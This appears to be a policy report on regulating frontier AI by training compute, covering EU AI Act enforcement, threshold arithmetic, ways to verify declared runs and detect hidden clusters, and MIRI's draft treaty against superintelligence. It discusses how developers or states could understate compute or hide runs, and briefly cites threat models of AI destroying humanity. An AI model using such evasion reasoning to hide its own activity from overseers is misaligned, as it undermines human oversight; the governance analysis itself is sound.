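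Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters for others to download. If the licence is free and open, the Act excuses them from some of the documentation and from appointing an EU representative. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, doesn't qualify. These exemptions end if the model poses systemic risk, so a free model above 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as a commercial one. Enforcement is harder for open-weight models because people keep the copies they have downloaded even if the Commission orders the developer to withdraw the model.

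### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the evaluations can take place before release. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments to the Act postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), but the powers over general-purpose models started on time.

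Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The startup with $20 million in revenue could be fined €15 million, most of a year's revenue, while California could not fine it at all. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

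The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he is a lawyer whose firm represents providers.

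According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. As Mondaq describes them, neither set was about training compute or missing notifications.

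Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Mondaq nevertheless describes these requests as legally binding. They rest on Article 91, a separate power over general-purpose models. Under that article, each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model. No fine against a model provider appears to have followed by early December 2026.

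Most leading developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information. Kodama and Chen explain that the Code requires a company to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days. Unlike in California, this applies even if the theft harms nobody.

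Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. The safety requests suggest that the AI Office is already doing something like this. Every developer above the threshold has the same duty, but a regulator with limited staff will usually check the leaders first. Those leaders are mostly American, and President Trump has threatened the EU over an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

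### How a fixed threshold creates a sequence

How long after the leader a follower crosses a fixed threshold depends on how far behind it is when the leader crosses, and on how fast its own training compute grows:

delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(follower's yearly growth)

For a follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute and grows it fivefold a year, this is log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

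| Follower's compute when the leader crosses | Delay at 5× growth a year | Delay at 2× growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the leader's | 12 months | 28 months |
| One tenth | 17 months | 40 months |
| One hundredth | 34 months | 80 months |

A fixed threshold therefore requires the leading developers to report first and nearly all developers to report eventually, without a second negotiation. A follower that can't get enough chips stays below the threshold for longer, and one that relies on distillation may never reach it.

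Forecasts of how quickly this will happen vary widely. Epoch AI's list already has more models above 10^25 FLOP than the lowest projection Erben and colleagues gave for August 2026, even without any models from that year.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) looked at 10^26 FLOP. Its researchers projected the size of the largest run each year from spending on hardware, the performance a dollar buys and the length of training. They assumed that other models would fall below the largest in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, with an adjustment for how many developers stay close to the frontier. They counted only notable, publicly known models, and counted versions built on the same pretraining run once. The results, published in May 2025, were:

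| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. There has been no good count since then to compare with the forecast. The median projection assumed that the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. It may be too high, given the probable drop in compute with GPT-5 and Anthropic's reported statement about its 2026 models. These two cases are weak evidence about the whole industry, since other developers may have kept scaling. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection. A complete list would give a much better count of models above 10^25 FLOP.

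### Raise the threshold, index it or leave it

The Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26 FLOP, because the current figure catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and reviewing it twice a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, this tenfold increase would postpone the problem by only about 17 months. If Anthropic's reported statement is right, the increase would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the company's 2026 models, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one.

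If the threshold were indexed to the largest known run, regulators would not have to keep raising it. A threshold of a tenth of Grok 4's estimated compute, for example, would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In Epoch AI's median projection, 11 notable models released in 2030 would be within a factor of ten of the largest run, a far more manageable number than 235. Another option is to rank models by training compute, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* does in defining frontier models as those in the top ten at release.

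Under either version, a developer's duties depend on what its rivals have done, which it may not know. One company's very large run could release several others from their duties even though their models were no less dangerous. A developer that always used one-twentieth of the leader's compute would never have to report under the one-tenth rule, but it would cross a fixed threshold about 22 months after the leader if compute grew fivefold a year.

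If the Commission keeps the current threshold, more and more developers will have to report. That is reasonable for notification, because a notice is only one estimate and an explanation and takes little work to prepare. Requiring all of them to do the full Article 55 risk work is harder to justify, and the AI Office would struggle to check it.

Erben and colleagues point out that whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Regulators would need to raise it as the frontier advances if they want to learn what the newest models can do, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to catch every model with a given dangerous capability. Erben and colleagues also warn that any definition of training compute encourages developers to design around it, and that researchers still poorly understand how capability relates to risk.

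The best compromise is probably to keep notification at 10^25 FLOP and apply the heavier duties only near the frontier. The Commission would then have the compute figures it needs to set the higher threshold, at least for models intended for Europe, and could see which developers behind the frontier were catching up. The rebuttal procedure already allows something similar, but each of these developers has to make its own case.

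## How a declared training run can be checked and an undeclared one found

The European Commission relies on companies to report how much compute they used to train a model. A company could deceive the Commission, or any other authority that relies on declarations, by understating the size of a run or not declaring it. Erben and colleagues discuss how a regulator with legal power over companies could detect both. Detection is harder between rival states, because a government might help its own companies cheat.

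*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how states could check each other's compliance with such agreements. RAND, an American research organisation, published it as a working paper before formal peer review. Baker and colleagues look for checks that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation, and they consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced AI chips running for several months.

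### Two declarations and four checks

Under this scheme, companies would declare which large clusters they own and what they use large clusters for. One way to organise the ownership declarations is a chip registry, which lists individual chips with their owners and locations.

A declaration of use would contain far more than a European notice does, including the model's weights, the training data, the training code and intermediate results. All of this would go into a protected computer, which would run agreed tests and release only their results, so inspectors would not normally read the material itself.

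Inspectors then have four things to establish:

- The declared run took place as described.
- The run and the model complied with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large job.
- Nobody has a large cluster that they did not declare.

If the only rule is to report training compute, a developer complies simply by reporting truthfully, but inspectors still have to verify its reports and look for undeclared runs. A developer that cheats will usually choose the method least likely to be caught, so a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check. It could also split a secret run between spare time on a declared cluster and a small hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest making each check able to detect violations of, say, half the size that matters.

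### The six layers

Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could cover all four checks by itself, so using several would give inspectors a backup if one failed.

| Layer | What it observes | What it needs | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Code and data on each chip | Secure chips, perhaps replacing existing ones | Weights, data and code, if the protection fails | Current chips probably not secure enough |
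| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Devices vetted by both sides | Samples of that data | Simple versions could be fitted to existing clusters; the strongest need new hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signals | Meters, and trusted computers to repeat parts of a run | Little from the meters, much more from the repeated parts | Meters exist; the analysis has unsolved problems |
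| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Safe channels, legal protection, perhaps rewards | Anything staff reveal beyond the agreed subjects | Ready |
| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts fit the declaration | Access to staff and agreed questions | The same | Ready |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | No agreement | Whatever they find | Already exists |

Records made by the chips would give the most precise view of a training run. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, and that software could sign a record of which code and data produced which model. But the developer under inspection has the chips in its own building, and the inspecting state may not trust the company that made them. Baker and colleagues point to the poor record of such security technologies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module.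 Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in these technologies at Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because they are separate devices, which engineers can design for security alone. A tap records a random sample of the data moving through a cluster, and inspectors compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced. Taps placed further from the chips record less, so manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware next to the chips to record everything that passes between them.

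Sensors show roughly how long the chips were busy, but not whether they ran the declared job. To check this, a trusted computer would repeat randomly chosen segments of the training, starting from one saved copy of the model and checking that the result matches the next saved copy. A developer might try to forge records that pass this test. Researchers have proposed defences but tested them only in limited experiments. Precise measurements might also require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

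The methods that rely on people are much cheaper. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, any of whom might notice that a declaration was false. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send all relevant staff to an office run by the inspecting side, so that an employer can't tell who reported something. A state could still entrust a secret run to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and AI systems may reduce the number of people such a run needs.

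In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their reliability unclear. The more cautious view seems right for a secret government project, but a company whose staff can resign and talk to journalists would find it much harder to keep a large run secret.

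### Checking a declared run of 10^26 FLOP

Simple arithmetic can expose some false declarations. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, or 2.9 million chip-days. Assuming each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the run uses about 97 GWh of electricity. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would draw a steady 42 MW for 96 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses about 1 kW per chip, which would reduce the total to 69 GWh.

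Suppose the developer declares only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just below the European threshold. Several records could contradict it:

| Record | Who holds it | Actual run | Declared run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | Utility or data-centre operator | 97 GWh | 7.8 GWh |
| Chip-time | Cloud provider | 69 million chip-hours | 5.6 million chip-hours |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | Cloud provider and developer | $139 million | $11 million |
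| Duration on 30,000 chips | Job logs and staff | 96 days | Under 8 days |
| Training data for a model with a trillion parameters | Developer | 16.7 trillion tokens | 1.3 trillion tokens |

The developer might say that the run took 96 days because the chips were inefficient, but utilisation would then have been about 3%, compared with the usual 20% to 60%. A more plausible excuse is that the cluster spent the other 88 days serving customers or running experiments. Inspectors can test this only if the developer has to declare those jobs too, which is why Baker and colleagues want developers to declare every large use. But the European notification duty covers only the model.

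A mismatch does not prove cheating. Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and only later impose penalties or demand that a cluster pause.

A smaller lie would pass this check. The same 69 million chip-hours could produce anything from 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation to 1.5 × 10^26 at 60%. A developer that wanted to stay below the American threshold could therefore declare 9 × 10^25, and the figure would be consistent with its electricity readings and cloud bill. Erben and colleagues would treat estimates that differ more than tenfold as evidence of a false report, but say that a twofold difference between honest estimates is normal. More precise meters would not solve this problem, because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the movement of data and the cooling.

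A developer could use the same uncertainty to hide a second run. If inspectors assume 40% utilisation and the developer secretly achieves 60%, the declared run takes only 46 million chip-hours, leaving 23 million, enough for an undeclared run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors assume 60% and an honest developer manages only 40%, a third of its chip-time looks suspicious. Baker and colleagues prefer a high assumption and suggest helping honest developers train efficiently enough to meet it, though a leading state may not want to give a rival that help.

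The check is most convincing when someone other than the developer holds the records. Cloud providers already measure their customers' chip-time for billing. But Erben and colleagues point out that some developers own their cloud provider or are closely tied to it, and that others could split a run between several providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer their cloud records as proof. Even then, the Commission would be comparing documents, so it could find inconsistencies but not a consistent set of forgeries.

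### Finding a cluster that nobody declared

These records don't help if the authority doesn't know the cluster exists. To find undeclared clusters, it can look for suspicious buildings or track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, because developers can increasingly spread a run over many data centres and because a building is easier to hide than a global supply chain.

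Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of them, only three firms produce the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. A registry could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a declared site. Inspectors would count the chips there, and cameras would show whether anyone moved them. Baker and colleagues think checking random samples would be enough, and that users with only a few chips could be exempt.

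Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If each performed as well as an H100, 3% of them would be enough for the 30,000-chip cluster. No one has shown that such a cluster exists, but a registry that began with only new chips could not rule it out.

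How easily inspectors can find a building depends on its size. The training times below assume 40% utilisation, and the power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's 1 kW per chip.

| H100 equivalents | Power | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | Usually visible to satellites, unless the owner hides it |
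| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | Has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 79 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

A cluster small enough to escape satellite detection would take most of a year or longer to reach 10^26 FLOP, but could reach 10^25 in about a month. A lower threshold covers more models but requires inspectors to find much smaller sites. Several hidden sites could also share one run, and newer chips do more work with the same power. Scher and Thiergart warn that a strict agreement might require monitoring data centres with only 5,000 chips.

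The evidence for the satellite figures is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open-source classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that no one can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. Baker and colleagues also think satellite images are too easy to evade, and consider them only a supplement to the six layers.

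Some cheaper measures would help a domestic regulator. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud providers identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and that chip sellers report large sales. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter version, in which a cloud provider would confirm that a developer had notified its government before renting the developer enough chips for a large run. This check would stop an undeclared run before it started, but only on rented machines.

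### What leaders and followers would expose

The two declarations carry different risks for leading and following developers. For a leader, the declaration of use is the riskier of the two, because a follower who obtained the leader's weights and training code could skip a lot of expensive experimentation. Inspections inside a working data centre carry a similar risk, since even a visitor who never sees the code might learn how the leader connects and cools its machines.

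Baker and colleagues consider a declaration of chip ownership less sensitive, but a follower may disagree, particularly if the leader's government restricts its access to chips. A registry would show how many chips the follower had obtained despite export controls and perhaps which suppliers had sold them. It would also give a military rival a list of targets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that location and computing capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information.

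Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that a state can protect its data centres through deterrence and physical shielding. Their reply is less reassuring for a state with a few large data centres and a much stronger rival, and it doesn't address export controls.

Their argument about trade is more promising. The United States restricts chip exports to whole countries partly because it can't tell how buyers will use them. If it could verify how the chips were used, it might allow more sales. A follower could then gain chips by declaring the ones it has, if the leader's government made a credible offer.

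The order of the declarations therefore matters even if both sides eventually make the same ones. Starting with a chip registry puts more of the burden on a follower, while starting with detailed checks of training runs puts more of it on a leader.

### Checking without learning the secrets

Most proposals try to reduce these risks by letting inspectors learn only the answer to an agreed question. One method is confidential computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have. Each side encrypts its data so that only an agreed program on a particular machine can read it. The program might calculate a model's training compute from the developer's records and release only whether the total matches the declaration. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run safety tests confidentially. However, the UN Scientific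 Advisory Board warns that confidential computing is probably not secure against every state.

The two sides could instead build a small data centre that both guard. The inspecting side would supply and run the computers, while the developer would control what left the building. Inspectors could repeat parts of a training run there and take away only a yes-or-no result. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order", because each side must be sure the other hasn't hidden a transmitter or tampered with the machines.

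*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network tap that needs less trust. It would sit where data enters and leaves a data centre and compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. Only the hashes would go to the inspectors, and the owner could monitor the cable carrying them to confirm that nothing else was sent. Later, inspectors would pick hashes at random and ask the owner to produce the matching data inside a protected facility. With 3,200 random checks, they would have a 96% chance of catching an owner who had falsified one record in a thousand.

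Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret run out of the data centre, but would not directly detect the run. It would also depend on guards or cameras to ensure the data centre has no other connections, and would do nothing about undeclared data centres.

Location is harder to keep confidential. A chip could show roughly where it is by exchanging signals with several distant servers and measuring the delay. This might identify the country without giving a rival the address, but even the country would reveal a chip that had been moved there in breach of export controls. Inspectors who visit to count the chips would learn the address anyway. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also fake the result.

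All these methods restrict what inspectors can investigate. A program that answers one question can't follow up an unexpected result. A human inspector can, but only by seeing more of the developer's work.

### What is ready to use

Physical inspection is the most developed of the technical checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors continuously verify how chips are used and switch off any whose use they could not verify with enough confidence.

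Scher and Thiergart thought that most other methods needed years of research, but that engineers could design and test a secure monitoring processor attached to existing chips in less than two years. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. In 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of their report still listed better protection against tampering as work to be done. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed widely about verification hardware for use between states. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

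Scher and Thiergart also propose that inspectors divide a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips and limit the data that can flow between groups. This would need only minor changes to existing technology. The chips could still answer users' questions, but could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates that training requires. Under a reporting duty, a developer could accept these limits on clusters it did not use to train large models, so inspectors would have fewer clusters to examine closely. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful about using outside measurements, such as power use, to distinguish training from other work. They consider these measurements too coarse to complete any of the four checks.

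Erben and colleagues could recommend simpler methods because a European regulator can demand documents and fine a company that lies. A government has no such power over a rival state. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. States could therefore start verifying an agreement soon if they admitted inspectors to their data centres. But the inspectors would see more than they would through the confidential methods still under development, and the side that admitted them first would take the greater risk.

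## A draft agreement led by the United States and China, introduced in stages

A team at MIRI has drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would admit each other's inspectors at the same time, so that neither had to go first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further than a reporting duty. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to build it safely. The team thinks this could take decades. It also sketches six stages from the present situation to the full agreement and beyond, and the early ones consist mostly of reporting.

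### Which runs need approval and which are banned

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report before the start, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Banned |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European notification threshold and a hundredth of the American one. It would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the time of the draft, between 50 and 100 existing models had passed the ban's threshold. Companies could keep running those models for users, but they couldn't train successors on the same scale. The agreement's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

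Runs in the middle band need permission as well as a report. The report includes all the training code and data, plus an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. They also check that the developer uses only techniques from an approved list. A French university planning a run of 10^23 FLOP would therefore need the consent of both governments.

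The drafters set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about four years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The agreement therefore also bans research that would make training general-purpose models much more efficient.

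### The register and the 16-chip limit

Each member would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A laboratory with two standard eight-chip servers would be exempt, but a third server in the same building would bring it under the rule. The register would list each cluster's location, its chips and their serial numbers, and how the chips are connected. Members would update it every 90 days and would need approval to move chips.

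The drafters' timetable for finding the clusters is slower than the legal deadline. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest could take two years. Starting with the largest makes sense, since 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Many of the first inspectors would therefore go to the United States, which has the world's largest AI data centre. The drafters acknowledge that phased deadlines could give states more chance to hide chips.

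The 16-chip limit should make it impractical to break the main ban by using unmonitored chips. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so they need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The drafters assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which shortens this to two years.

| Limit reached | 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% | 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% | 64 H100s, 8-bit, 50% |
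|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 18 days | 7 days | 2 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 6 months | 10 weeks | 18 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (general ban) | 5 years | 2 years | 6 months |

The post-training ban is much easier to break. Someone with 16 unregistered chips could download an open-weight model and train it past the limit within six months. The chips would have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, which is too little for ordinary training of the largest models but enough for smaller ones. This gap is serious because developers now get much of a model's capability from post-training.

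One reader objected online that the 16-chip limit was too low. The largest known runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s nearly 2,000 years, and those runs had caused no catastrophe. The reader proposed allowing 64 chips, which would still need about 50 years to match a frontier model even if training became ten times more efficient. The drafters replied that they had based the limit on their ban at 10^24 FLOP, 500 times below the largest runs, and that 8-bit arithmetic was the better assumption. Their reply holds if the ban's threshold is right, because 64 chips could reach it in six months. But it doesn't address the reader's more basic point that far larger runs have caused no disaster, which the drafters answer with their argument for leaving a wide margin.

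### Two governments with vetoes

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates registers and inspections. The council could also amend the agreement without a vote by its other members.

A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. Because approval requires consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The drafters also expect both governments to check each other with their own intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to pass on everything it received, which would weaken the protection for developers' code and data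 because one recipient would be a rival government.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same compute thresholds but a different council. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority could order an inspection. The treaty's agency would keep details of declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. If the agency didn't respond to a report within 30 days, the run could go ahead. This version protects secrets better and stops the United States or China from shielding itself. But each would have only one of the 15 votes on inspections of its own data centres, so both would have less reason to join.

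### Chips as a reward for joining

Members of MIRI's proposed coalition could normally buy AI chips from one another, but states outside it generally could not, nor could they buy the machines for making chips. Because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, an excluded state would gradually lose computing capacity even if it hid the chips it had. It could still rent chips in a member's monitored data centre, although MIRI suggests members could end this too. Taiwan, home of TSMC, could declare itself bound without formally joining, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

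This offer would meet the needs of a government that wants chips to run existing models in its hospitals and businesses. It would be less attractive to one that wants to overtake the leading developers, because it could not use the chips for that.

China would have further reasons to hesitate. Even sales of chipmaking machines between members would need the council's consensus, so Washington could keep blocking sales to China, and Beijing could block sales to American factories. The drafters worry that a state might join, build up its factories and then leave. China is also developing its own chip industry, and foreign chips will be worth less to it as that industry succeeds. It would also have to register its smuggled chips, which the drafters estimate at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. Beijing would probably not declare these chips unless Washington first promised not to punish the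 suppliers.

Violators would first face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The council would review the action, but the member would not need its permission first. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

These threats apply to members as well as outsiders, so in theory they cover the United States and China. The drafters cite attacks on nuclear and weapons sites in Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither of those countries had nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States would be far more dangerous for the attacker, so the threat is much less credible there.

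### The six stages

The drafters call their staged path hypothetical, "rather than a recommendation". They suggest some conditions for ending the halt, but none for moving from one early stage to the next. The conditions in the last column for the first four stages are inferences from what the next stage would require.

| Stage | Who takes part | What they disclose or accept | What must be true before the next stage |
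|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First transparency measures | United States and China, perhaps others | A joint declaration, a pledge not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and limited figures on chips and research | Each government knows where its own large clusters are |
| 2. Regular disclosure | United States and China; others volunteer less detailed figures | Yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and data centres, and notice of major runs | The reports match what the other side's intelligence agencies can see |
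| 3. Negotiation and trials | United States and China lead; others make safety commitments | Tests of ways to verify chip use, and talks on the full limits | The tests work and both governments want a halt |
| 4. Full agreement | All members | The bans, register and inspections | Members have found the clusters and the halt is holding |
| 5. Preparation | All members | Joint work on safety and on AI's economic and political effects | Researchers have a long record of solving safety problems and agree on a method |
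| 6. Superintelligence | All members | Development using the solutions found in stage 5 | |

Stage 2 is the closest to a pure reporting duty. The yearly reports cover what each system is for and can do, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres. They leave out model weights and algorithms, which protects the leader's most valuable secrets, but the follower gets no similar protection for the locations of its data centres. Much also depends on the threshold for giving notice of a run, which the draft leaves to negotiation. If it were 10^26 FLOP, most early notices would probably come from American companies.

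Stage 4 requires a much larger sacrifice than the earlier stages because a government must give up large training runs altogether. Through stage 3, it gives up some secrecy but can still train whatever it likes, and it can leave simply by ending its reports. A government that never intended to accept the halt could therefore collect information about its rival through stage 3 and then leave.

Leaving the full agreement requires 12 months' notice. The departing state would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and would still face the threat of attack. If it refused to give up this equipment, the leader would be in the better position, because it would have more chips and its large data centres could have stayed where they were, allowing it to resume large training runs quickly.

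The drafters recognise this danger. If the chips and factories were destroyed, a state could need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the use of existing AI. They judge that monitoring makes such destruction unnecessary. They also mention a stronger safeguard, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters.

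### Two designs with a different order

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would allow large training runs under supervision. Auditors would examine models trained above a compute threshold, as well as the developer's security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

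The compute threshold determines which developers must report first. Scholefield and colleagues review earlier proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen H100s reach 10^21 FLOP in less than two days, so that threshold would cover almost every serious developer from the start. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would first cover the leading developers and a limited number of those behind them.

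Each institute may be able to carry out detailed evaluations only on models from its own country, because these can require security clearances and access to a model's weights. Governments would then have to accept each other's results. This would suit an American developer that didn't want Chinese auditors to have access to its weights, but China would have to trust an American institute to pause an American company. The tests are also immature, and the UK institute has acknowledged that they can't certify a system as safe.

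Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would put the main burden on followers, because a state without a certified domestic system for regulating AI could not import advanced chips. Under a similar proposal by Trager and others, which Scholefield and colleagues describe, an international organisation would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. An import ban would have little effect on a leader that makes its own chips or controls their supply. Such a leader would be bound only if the agreement also required certification to export chips or train large models.

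| | MIRI's full agreement | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader gives up first | Larger training runs | Privacy from auditors, and the freedom to continue a risky run | Chip sales to uncertified states |
| What the follower gives up first | The chance to catch up through larger runs, and secrecy about its chips | Little, until its runs reach the threshold | Full control over its domestic AI rules |
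| Who can stop midway at least cost | The leader, if it keeps its chips | A follower still below the threshold | The chip exporter |

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a follower could watch the leader go through several audits, or even a pause, and leave just before its own first audit. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, an exporter could stop supplying chips after the importer had already changed its laws. The importer would keep the chips it had bought but would need replacements within a few years. To make the exchange fairer, the exporter could deliver chips in instalments as the importer completed each part of its regulatory system.

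Chip access is a better reward under both designs than under MIRI's, because a follower that complied could still train large models. For the same reason, both designs would do less to prevent the outcome MIRI fears.

### The American lead and other objections

MIRI's drafters admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", and the 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* repeats this. The drafters argue that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous than giving up the lead. They also think the lead is short, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone.

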